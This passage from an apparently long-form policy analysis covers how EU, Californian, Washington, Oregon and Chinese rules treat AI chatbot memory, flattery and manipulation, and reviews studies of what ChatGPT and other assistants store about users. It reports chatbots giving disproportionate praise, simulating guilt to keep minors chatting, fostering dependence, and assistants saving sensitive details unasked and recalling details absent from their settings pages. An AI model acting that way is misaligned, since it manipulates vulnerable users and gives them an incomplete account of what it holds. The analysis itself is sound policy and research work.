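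Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of a vulnerability, even without a manipulative technique, and again requires material distortion and significant harm. The vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines' examples include a toy that sets children increasingly risky challenges, a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products, and a system that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory loans. Nora's loneliness after a move does not fall into any of the three categories, though depression could if it were severe enough to count as a disability.

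The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* make clear that the Act's bans can apply to general assistants. One example is a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Commission expects the provider to build in safeguards before release, such as safe design, user controls and restrictions on use. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

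The Act probably covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not one that praises a weak business plan or takes the user's side in every quarrel. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) recommends that the Act clearly recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, without requiring physical harm as well. The guidelines already list psychological harm as a separate category, so the Commission could partly achieve this without new legislation. It could, for instance, describe a companion chatbot whose users gradually withdraw from other people, and state how much withdrawal counts as harm.

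### What Article 50 makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act also sets transparency rules, which apply to far more systems. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Organisations that use AI to recognise people's emotions must inform the people concerned. Those that publish deepfakes, or some AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them.

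None of these duties covers memory. A provider can satisfy Article 50 by telling Nora that she is talking to an AI system, without mentioning that the system remembers her loneliness or that this memory shaped its answer. The rule on emotion recognition would not help either, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. A company would have to disclose its use of software that detects sadness in Nora's voice, but not software that infers it from what she types. She would have to rely on companies' general duty under the GDPR to explain how they use her data.

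The dates have caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records the publication of the amending regulation on July 24, and it entered into force three days later. (A separate proposal to amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.) The July regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Article 50 still applied from August 2, 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out.

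The one delay gave systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this extension did not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Both dates have now passed, so ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products must comply with all of Article 50.

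### California's law on children's chatbots

California has gone further than the EU in regulating what a chatbot may do with memory, though only for children. In 2026, its legislature considered two parallel bills on companion chatbots, SB 1119 and AB 2023. AB 2023 never became law, and the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30 (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10 with several other bills on children's use of the internet (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

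The bill changed a good deal over the summer. The privacy committee of the California State Assembly analysed an earlier version on July 1, and accounts based on that analysis misdescribe the law in several ways:

| | July version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off unless a parent consents | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 |
| Deletion of chats | Within 48 hours by default | No such rule |
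| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" answers | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise or flattery |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Anonymised and aggregated data | No such rule |

The law covers more than companion apps. It uses an existing Californian definition of a companion chatbot, which ChatGPT and Gemini can meet, according to the committee's analysis. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone. Under the second option, a company would have to keep memory off for adults too, until it actually knew they were adults.

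The final text from the California State Assembly defines "persistent conversational memory" as a chatbot's use of past conversations in future ones. If a 15-year-old told a chatbot on Monday that she had quarrelled with her only friend, the chatbot could not, by default, use that information in a new conversation on Tuesday. Only a parent with an account linked to hers could change this setting.

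The wording for 16- and 17-year-olds is harder to follow. A company can keep old chats for them to reopen and continue, provided it doesn't use the chats to build "durable profiles". It also appears able to turn full memory on by default if it has effective safeguards to stop memory from weakening the chatbot's other protections, for instance by preventing the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics. The legislature evidently saw memory as a safety problem as well as a privacy one, since this condition doesn't concern whether the memories are accurate or whether the teenager can see them.

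The definition has a large exception for information needed to protect the child's safety, identify the user, maintain device settings or "enable user preferences". "Prefers short answers" is clearly a preference, but a company might try to classify "Likes to be reassured" as one too. That would exempt the sort of entry that makes sycophancy more effective.

Turning memory off does not delete anything. The July version had an "ephemeral mode" that would have permanently removed chats from the company's systems within 48 hours. Without it, the company can keep a conversation on its servers even though the chatbot can't use it in later ones. The law requires a company to preserve the relevant records for at least three years if it has notified a parent about a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. Deletion within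 48 hours would have destroyed much of the evidence in a case like the Raines'.

Other rules deal directly with behaviour. A company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. The chatbot also must not claim to understand the child because of a special relationship. This rule is particularly relevant to memory, because a chatbot that remembers months of confidences can make this claim far more convincingly. Push notifications are off by default, and default time limits allow one hour per session and two hours a day.

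Companies also may not sell personal information collected through a child's use of the chatbot or use it to target advertisements in chats. They may show labelled advertisements based on a product interest the child expresses in the current session, as long as they don't use that interest to build a profile.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can sue over breaches of the rules on memory defaults and behaviour, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

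The transition to SB 1119 looks badly drafted. The bill removes older duties towards minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. New California laws normally take effect on January 1, so those duties would normally end on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement rules start. Unless the legislature fixes this, children could have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

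### Washington, Oregon and China

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both passed in 2026, take effect in January 2027. Neither requires companies to turn memory off by default. Washington's law requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors. These techniques include prompting a minor to come back for companionship, simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave, and giving excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use. The state treats violations as breaches of its Consumer Protection Act, so individuals can sue.

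Oregon's law has a similar rule on simulated distress. It also restricts rewards or affirmations that a chatbot gives minors at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, a technique also used in slot machines. People who are harmed can seek actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under both laws, memory matters mainly as a means of influencing the user. If a companion says "You promised you'd tell me about the exam" as a teenager tries to log off, it is using a remembered detail to create guilt. A court could consider the remark without deciding whether the company should have stored the detail.

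China's rules deal with dependence more directly, and they cover adults. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited providers from making psychological control, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and gave users the option to delete their chat history. The final measures, in force since July 15, 2026, also bar providers from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. The ban on design goals may be hard to enforce, because few companies would put such goals in writing.

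### Who has to prove purpose or effect

That problem affects every rule that depends on purpose. Under Washington's rule on praise, a prosecutor would want internal documents to prove what the praise is designed to do. The best evidence might be records of a test comparing two versions of a chatbot, in which staff warned that one was more flattering and the company released it because people chatted with it longer. Attorneys general can demand such records during an investigation, but a parent usually can't obtain them until a lawsuit is well under way. Many companies will also have an innocent explanation, since people may use a version more because it is better.

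Proving that a chatbot's answers affected users requires comparing what they did with what they would have done if it had answered differently. For one person this is close to impossible, because nobody can rerun the same conversation with a different answer. It is feasible across many users, because a company can give two groups different versions and compare how often they return or how they feel. But regulators can't easily run such an experiment themselves, and a company that fears the result has a reason not to run it.

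The July version of SB 1119 would have raised both problems. It defined an answer as "sycophantic" if it endorsed what the user liked or wanted and its main aim or result was to keep the user engaged. An answer was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to have the substantial effect of impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition subjective and hard to implement, and asked legislators to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called it too vague to comply with. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might clarify it.

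The final text largely follows the coalition's suggestion. A court can judge whether praise is disproportionate by reading the conversation, without knowing why the company built the chatbot that way or what the child did next. For example, it would be disproportionate to respond to a school essay with "You're the most gifted writer I've ever met" rather than feedback such as "Your opening paragraph is clear, but the ending repeats it". Some cases will be harder to judge, but courts regularly apply similar standards, such as whether a person acted reasonably.

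The change also creates a loophole, because a chatbot can encourage dependence without praising anyone. The law addresses claims of a special relationship, such as telling the 15-year-old "Nobody gets you like I do". But a proportionate, kind remark such as "After what happened with your friend, today must have been hard" might bind her to the chatbot more closely than flattery would. Keeping memory off by default covers some of this gap, because the chatbot would not know about the friend, but it no longer helps once a parent has turned memory on.

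A single flattering answer would not violate the law, since companies only have to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the company's training, testing or monitoring was inadequate. This is fair to companies, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write, but it means the case again depends on the company's records rather than the transcript. A parent who sues must also prove that the violation caused the child's harm, which again raises the difficulty of proving effects.

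In Europe, a regulator must show only that distortion and harm are reasonably likely, which is easier than proving that they happened. But the guidelines suggest several defences for providers, including transparency, user controls, compliance with other laws and adherence to industry standards. A company with a visible memory page and an off switch could cite the first two. Nora's case shows why neither is a complete defence. She could see the entry and turn memory off at any time, but she had no reason to do so before the assistant misused what it had stored.

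### What an audit could measure

Independent audits could give regulators some of the evidence they lack. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that AB 1405 became law the day before SB 1119 did. The version that should therefore apply leaves out detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 covers the whole profession.

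Under either version, auditors examine mainly whether a company has policies to meet each requirement and follows them. Their reports must describe the company's safeguards and how it tested them. Auditors can see all reasonably necessary documents, but the law does not explicitly entitle them to run their own experiments on the chatbot. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause, while the public receives a shorter summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many of the small companion apps where dependence is most likely.

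TechNet, an industry group, objected that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing would. The last point has some force if auditors only check paperwork, because a company could follow a thorough policy on flattery and still release a sycophantic chatbot.

A more useful audit would test how memory changes the assistant's behaviour. An auditor could create two accounts, put "Feels left out by friends" in the profile of one, and ask both the same 200 questions about invitations, quarrels and plans. Suppose the assistant advised staying away from other people in 20 answers without the entry and 50 with it. The auditor would know that memory had changed the advice, because nothing else differed. People who did not know which account each answer came from could then judge whether the difference was sensible.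 Some of it might be, since a lonely person may need different advice from a sociable one.

Behavioural tests would measure what the assistant does, but not what happens to the people who use it. For that, an auditor would need the company's data on how long users stay and whether they come back after trying to leave, and perhaps surveys of their wellbeing over several months. Collecting this would involve more monitoring of the people the rules protect. A practical compromise would be to require behavioural tests from every large provider and to study users only when those tests reveal a problem.

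### Warmth and manipulation

A regulator also has to decide which kinds of friendliness are acceptable. The committee's analysis quotes research that finds real benefits in companion chatbots, such as emotional support, constant availability and conversation without judgment. It also quotes that research on the danger that frictionless company will crowd out other people. An assistant can use the same remembered detail to encourage a user to see friends or to stay at home. "You said Tom always makes you laugh, so why not go?" relies on memory and warmth as much as the advice to stay at home does.

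The new state laws offer a partial answer by focusing on moments when the company's interests are likely to conflict with the user's, such as when someone wants to stop chatting, spend money, or talk to a parent or doctor. Discouraging a child from confiding in an adult has no obvious benefit for the child, so a regulator can object to a chatbot doing this without having to define a healthy friendship. Rules on general flattery are much harder to apply, because praise can be honest and deserved, and a child who has just failed an exam may need more of it than usual.

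Opponents also raised free speech objections. American Innovators Network argued that the July ban on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts laws that limit expression. The committee's staff replied that the government may regulate an AI system operating on its own, as long as it does not infringe the rights of human speakers or listeners. They also argued that the bill was generally limited to conduct that would probably be unlawful if an adult did it to a child. That last argument is convincing for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, but less so for flattery, since adults may lawfully give children exaggerated praise.

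Most of these American rules apply only to users under 18, though Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked California to extend SB 1119 to all users. There is a real case for protecting adults, because the attorneys general cited deaths and psychosis among people of various ages, including some with no known vulnerability. But an adult may knowingly choose a companion that is affectionate, partial and full of praise, and a general ban on flattery would override that choice. Extending only the rules about leaving, paying and seeking help to adults would interfere with that choice much less. Those rules would not have changed the answer Nora received about the birthday, since she wasn't trying to leave the chat, buy anything or get help.

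## The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules point out that many users like being remembered. Nora's assistant gave bad advice about a birthday, but the same memory could save her from explaining her allergy every time she wants dinner. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this case in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (May 2026). In it, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, advises governments to "regulate harmful outcomes, not memory, learning, or personalization itself".

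### Choice, convenience and earlier scares

Castro defines autonomy as the practical ability to get what one wants, as well as freedom from influence. Castro draws on Herbert Simon's observation that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Nora can't compare every restaurant in a city, so an assistant that picks out the few suitable ones arguably gives her more real choice, and she can still ignore its suggestions.

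The evidence comes from shops and streaming services. Recommendations generated about 30% of page views at Amazon, and Netflix reported in 2016 that they drove more than 80% of viewing. These figures show that people follow recommendations, but not that they end up better off, since a system that promoted whatever paid best could produce equally high figures. Netflix also shows a screenful of films, while an assistant may give only one answer, which makes its advice harder to compare with alternatives.

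Castro claims that users want to be remembered, citing a 2026 report by Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, and people's annoyance when a system makes them enter the same details again. Castro accepts that people tell pollsters they worry about data collection, but gives more weight to the fact that they keep paying for navigation apps, streaming and AI assistants. Those payments are weak evidence that people want memory in particular, because someone who subscribes to ChatGPT gets memory along with everything else.

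Castro also argues that new technology tends to set off a "privacy panic" that later looks exaggerated. In the 2000s, campaigners called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips" and feared that retailers would use them to follow customers around. The tags came to be used mostly for stock control, toll collection and contactless cards. But Castro's own history includes a counterexample. A Netscape engineer developed web cookies in 1994 to make online shopping carts work, and companies soon used them to track people's behaviour, much as critics feared.

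ITIF supports rules that let users see what kinds of information companies retain or infer, delete stored information, and move their profiles elsewhere. It objects to rules that treat every inference as suspect or require constant permission prompts. The People-First limit on using inferences such as "Eats gluten" is one example. ITIF would rather hold the company liable if the pasta made Nora ill, but she would then have to prove the cause, and liability would do little about smaller mistakes.

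ITIF partly agrees with the supporters of regulation about behavioural effects. Castro lists manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that warrant rules. However, ITIF wants regulators to focus on "demonstrable harms", and it is very hard to demonstrate harm from a year of slightly bad advice.

### Existing law and companies' own incentives

The large platforms argue that existing EU law makes the Digital Fairness Act unnecessary. Their objection has some force, because overlapping laws can conflict. Jitse Goutbeek of the European Policy Centre, who supports the Act, gives the example of a company that wants to test an AI system for bias. The AI Act encourages the company to use sensitive data for this, but the GDPR may give it no legal ground to do so.

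Goutbeek replies to the platforms that enforcement takes too long. The Commission had opened four investigations into TikTok since 2024, but only one had reached a final decision by November 2025. It concerned a scheme that paid users for screen time, which TikTok had quickly withdrawn. TikTok still had the addictive features that prompted the first investigation. Slow enforcement could justify hiring more investigators rather than passing more laws, and Goutbeek concedes that another set of abstract principles would make things worse. Goutbeek instead proposes a list of flat bans, for instance on companion chatbots whose advertising model rewards addiction.

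In California, TechNet argued that the legislature was moving too soon. The state's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, dates from October 2025, and companies' first annual reports under it are not due until July 2027, so legislators had no record of whether it worked when they took up SB 1119. Plaintiffs could also already sue under older law. After the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a Florida judge let a product liability case against Character.AI proceed, and it later settled. But that case began only after a child had died, and a settlement does not bind other companies.

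Opponents of new rules also argue that companies will offer good controls anyway because users want them. ITIF cites Uber's public promise not to set individual prices using characteristics such as race, phone model or battery level. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 1119 lists several voluntary measures by chatbot companies, including OpenAI's announcement that parents could turn off the chatbot's memory for their teenager and Character.AI's ban on users under 18. Both were announced after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which suggests the companies were responding to legal pressure more than to competition. Competition also gives companies a reason not to offer good controls, since customers are less likely to leave a company that has a fuller profile of them.

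### Costs for small companies

A legal review costs roughly the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million, so detailed rules are likely to burden small companies most. ITIF argues that the GDPR had this effect, reducing investment in European startups and strengthening the large platforms.

Some of ITIF's evidence is weaker than its argument. ITIF cites a 2019 review for the fall in investment, which Castro co-wrote for its own Center for Data Innovation. Its evidence for the advantage to large platforms is a study of App Tracking Transparency, which is an Apple policy for apps, not a law. ITIF also blames legal uncertainty over data and AI for delayed launches in Europe. One of its examples is Apple Intelligence, but Apple attributed that delay to competition rules. A better example is Meta's decision in 2024 to pause its AI launch after a request from the Irish regulator.

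American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119's yearly risk assessments and audits would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce added that audits under European law are expensive and lead to "a continuous loop of auditing". The committee's account of these objections includes no estimate of the cost. The signed law made audits less frequent and gave companies with lower revenue a temporary exemption.

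Exempting companies with low revenue would address the problem of cost, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. It would be better to vary the duties according to how hard they are to meet. Even a startup can show users a list of the entries it already stores, but rewriting every summary after a user deletes an entry takes substantial engineering work.

### People who rely on continuity

ITIF includes "accessibility needs" among the things people want an assistant to remember but does not develop the point, though it is one of the better arguments for restraint. Suppose Sam is blind and has told an assistant to describe every image and read tables row by row. If the assistant lost these instructions, Sam would find it hard to use until someone restored them. Someone who has trouble speaking or remembering after a brain injury might find it exhausting to explain their needs again.

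Several of the proposed limits would affect users like Sam more than other users. If memories expired automatically after three months, Sam would have to repeat the instructions four times a year. If courts read special category data as broadly as in *OT*, "Uses a screen reader" would be health data and need explicit consent, while "Prefers short answers" would not.

Supporters of limits can reply that an opt-in rule would still let Sam turn memory on, and that an expiry rule could exempt instructions a user gave deliberately, much as California's memory default for children exempts user preferences. The only remaining burden would be one more choice at the start, which should be small if the screen offering it is accessible. Sam also has a particular reason to want privacy, since a record of a disability could attract fraudsters.

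### A readable profile as a target

If users can see their full profile, so can anyone else who gets into their account. A thief with a stolen password could find the most useful parts in a minute from a summary sorted into health, work and relationships, instead of having to search years of chats. An abusive partner who knew Nora's phone code could find "Looking for a divorce lawyer" just as quickly. Deleting the entry beforehand might not be enough, because Gemini's new page keeps a history of changes.

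Police with a warrant could obtain the summary along with the chats, and they might mistake an inference such as "Planning to leave the country" for something Nora had said. A label showing that the system inferred it would help only if investigators took the label seriously.

ITIF is sceptical of a related fear, the "mosaic effect", in which harmless pieces of data combine to reveal something intimate. It argues that identifying people from scattered, anonymised data is often harder than critics suggest. That may be right, but an assistant's stored profile already groups a user's data under their name.

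The best reply to the security argument is that the profile exists whether or not Nora can read it. Before Google added its summary page, anyone holding an unlocked phone could ask Gemini what it knew about the owner. Hiding the page would make it harder for Nora to find mistakes and would give her little protection from her partner. Companies could instead ask for the password again before showing the profile, and alert the user when someone exports it. Neither measure would protect the profile from a warrant. Storing less would help against all three threats, so the security argument supports limiting memory more than leaving it alone.

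Age rules create a similar risk. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) covers the American KIDS Act, a children's online safety bill unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the bill would push services to collect driving licences, passports or facial scans to work out which users are teenagers. California's device signal reduces this risk because it gives only an age bracket.

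### Free speech

Rules on what a chatbot may say face a constitutional objection in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects social media companies' editorial decisions even when algorithms carry them out. A company that trained its chatbot to be warm and full of praise could claim similar protection. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, raised a related objection to the KIDS Act, arguing that the government may act against people who misuse a service but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech".

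The California committee's staff relied on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. She suggested that a system acting with more autonomy may have a weaker connection to any human's protected expression. When a language model generates a compliment, no employee has chosen the words. The staff also quoted the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who argue that AI programs have no self to express. But they accept that a model may convey its makers' ideas if a small group meticulously shapes its output to reflect their views. Oddly, this means a company could strengthen its free speech claim by controlling its chatbot's opinions more closely.

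Users have rights too, including a right to receive information. The staff doubted that courts would extend this right to text generated to keep a child engaged, but an adult who wanted a flattering companion would have a stronger claim. In the Setzer case, the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence. Because the case settled, no higher court will review that ruling, and the question remains open.

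The objection is strongest against rules such as California's on disproportionate praise, because a court has to judge the chatbot's words. A rule that keeps memory off by default is easier to defend because it concerns the use of data, but it could still be struck down. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs. A right to inspect and correct a profile would probably be the easiest to defend, since it doesn't restrict what the company or the chatbot can say to the user.

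### Opposition to a rule and objections to its wording

Lists of opponents can make an industry look more hostile to regulation than it is. The Chamber's coalition and TechNet opposed SB 1119 "unless amended". The committee described American Innovators Network's position the same way, but its closing list puts the group under plain opposition. The list also includes California's accountants, who wanted an exemption from the bill's new rules for auditors.

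Many of the objections were about drafting. The Chamber's coalition accepted that three of the bill's four types of harm followed familiar legal standards. It objected to the fourth, severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much in age and resilience. It also pointed out that the bill banned any use of a child's personal information that the chapter did not expressly authorise, but the chapter authorised none. Read literally, the ban could have stopped a chatbot from using a child's name even if a parent had agreed.

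TechNet complained that SB 1119 would add a second set of notices and a second self-harm procedure to those in SB 243. The signed law removes some of the older duties towards minors, which reduces the overlap.

Accepting other objections would have removed the substance of the rules. TechNet opposed mandatory outside audits. It also objected to universal time limits and memory defaults, because the bill would apply them to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work. No change of wording could satisfy the objection to audits, and the legislature kept the audit requirement. The legislature partly accepted the objection to memory defaults by setting looser memory rules for users aged 16 and over.

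### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that fail to stop a state law can ask Congress to pre-empt it, meaning override it with federal law. Supporters of pre-emption argue that one national standard would be cheaper to follow than dozens of state ones. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' chatbot laws.

Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws tried twice in 2025 to add the measure to a larger bill, first a budget bill in the summer and then the annual defence bill. Both attempts failed, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order does not try to nullify them directly, as State of AI explains. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block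 state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

Congress tried again in 2026. A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state rule on memory defaults would arguably have survived, because it governs how a company offers a product rather than how it develops a model. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would override state AI laws more generally. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it, mainly to address catastrophic risks. They had not published any text, so its effect on chatbot laws was unclear.

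The latest bills on advanced AI, including Trahan's revised one, leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The KIDS Act is more directly relevant because it would require parental controls for chatbots. The House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, after negotiators rewrote its pre-emption clause to allow stricter state laws. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a rival package. It would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards for children and offer family accounts that let parents manage chatbot use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The two chambers would have to settle their differences before either version could become law. Under the House version, California could probably keep its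 stricter rules on children's chatbots, including the memory default.

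## Does the visible profile show what the assistant holds?

ITIF and most supporters of new rules agree that people should be able to see and delete what an assistant remembers about them. They disagree about how well companies' own controls already allow this. If the settings page shows Nora everything the assistant can use, she can find "Eats gluten" and correct it without further legal help. If the page leaves the entry out, she would have to request her whole stored profile under the GDPR, which she would have no reason to do unless she already suspected a mistake. An incomplete page would therefore weaken the case for trusting companies' controls and also show how much the GDPR depends on users knowing what to ask for.

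Until 2026, the main source on this was the companies' own descriptions. Researchers then began to check them, some by collecting records from real users and others by inventing users.

### What ChatGPT saved about real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory. The researchers used the research platform Prolific to recruit 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR right of access and donated them. The histories recorded each memory update, so the researchers could match every entry with the message just before it. Sixty-five of the users had at least one entry.

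The study's best-known figure is that the system initiated 96% of the entries. The researchers searched the preceding messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and counted an entry as system-initiated if they found none. They found one in only 84 cases. But a user could ask for something lasting without using any of those words, for example by typing "From now on, answer in French". The terms listed in the paper are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share is probably somewhat below 96%, but the search must have missed hundreds of requests for the overall picture to change.

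The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the contents of the entries. It found psychological information in 52% of them, meaning they mentioned a mental state such as a desire, intention, emotion or belief, as in "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." Nearly three quarters of these entries concerned desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, so many of the 52% were not judgments like "Tends to worry too much about symptoms". Human annotators agreed with these labels 93% of the time.

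GPT-4o also classed 28% of the entries as personal data under the GDPR and 7% as special category data. Legally, the 28% is far too low. Any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data, and every entry belonged to somebody's account, so even "Prefers short answers" qualifies. The figure is closer to the share of entries that look personal when read on their own. It is also rough, because the model and the human annotators agreed only 74% of the time on the two legal categories.

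The 7% matters more, because more than half of the people with entries had at least one containing special category data, most often about health. OpenAI assured users on its help page at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information proactively. On the current page, it only warns that such information can appear in memory.

The accuracy of the entries is harder to establish. The paper describes 84% of them as directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure is actually the average share of words in an entry that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. This is a weak test because if Nora had typed "eats" and "gluten" anywhere in her chats, "Eats gluten" would get a perfect score despite being false. The comparison text also included earlier memory entries, so a mistake that ChatGPT copied from one entry to the next would look well supported. When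 the researchers compared entries with only the latest message, the overlap fell to 47%.

In a second, more informative test in the same study, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history. It judged that the user had stated 77% of the entries, directly or in other words, and that another 14% were logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. That comes to about 185 entries, or nearly three for each person who had any. Some of these may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not see. Others went too far beyond what the user wrote, as when a request for "bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana".

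These results suggest that ChatGPT's saved entries were mostly faithful to what people typed. They do not show whether the entries were still true, since an entry about a knee operation can remain long after the knee has healed. They also do not show what the settings page left out, because the researchers did not compare the entries with what users saw there.

### Health information in chats and in memory

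An incomplete page would be more worrying if memory concentrated the most sensitive parts of people's chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) looked for this in a larger set of donated histories, which ran up to February 2026 and covered 179,057 ChatGPT conversations by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 to identify health information and found it in 21.31% of the conversations but in 41.11% of 7,051 memory entries, which came from 766 of the users.

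Memory thus seems to contain health information about twice as often as chats do, but the study defined health information broadly. Details such as age, gender or occupation, which people often give as background to a medical question, made up 62% of the health disclosures in memory. Symptoms made up 4%, compared with 16% in chats.

The same model also scored each item's health risk from 1 to 5, with 1 for items that had no personal health data or only general content. It gave a 1 to 5,760 of the memory entries, leaving 18.3% with any health risk, compared with 21.1% of conversations. The apparent doubling therefore depends on which of the model's two labels one believes. High and extreme risks were almost equally common in memory (3.63%) and conversations (3.62%). Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnostic information, but their figures don't support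 this.

They argue more convincingly that memory makes passing problems look permanent. In one example, with details altered for privacy, a question about a current illness was recorded as "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". A later reader, or the model, couldn't tell from that wording that the cough might have cleared up in a week.

The study also supports the 96% figure from Dash and colleagues. It searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu as well as English, allowing for spelling mistakes, and found no request behind 95.36% of the memory entries. ChatGPT evidently saved most memories without being asked, for users in very different countries.

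Researchers may not be able to repeat either study on current accounts. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed users a summary by default instead of individual entries, and the export file no longer seemed to contain the entries. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* also described the new memory as harder to audit. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* of having to rely on "the assistant's interpretation of how it should configure itself". Users can switch back to the older list where the option is available. A formal request under Article 15 should also produce the entries, even if the export file omits them.

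### What the settings pages left out

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) compared settings pages with what assistants could recall. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details that ranged from a name and a postcode to a medical condition and alcohol use. In June and July 2026, they used software to pose as these people in chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using free accounts. The chat messages mentioned the details in requests for help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email, but never included a request to remember them.

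The researchers then deleted the chats but left memory on, so that the assistants could not simply search old conversations. They recorded what the settings page showed, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail by name. Later they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again. The results after these ordinary conversations were as follows:

| Assistant | Details on the settings page (of 83) | Details recalled when asked by name (of 83) | Correct answers with memory kept | Correct answers after full deletion |
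|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 (39.8%) | 59 (71.1%) | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 (30.1%) | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 (34.9%) | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 21 (25.3%) | 21 (25.3%) | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 32 (38.6%) | 40 (48.2%) | about 26% | 13.4% |

The counts of details in the table evidently include anything that came up in at least one trial. The last two columns give the share of individual answers that contained the right detail. That share is lower because an assistant might recall a detail once and miss it the next time.

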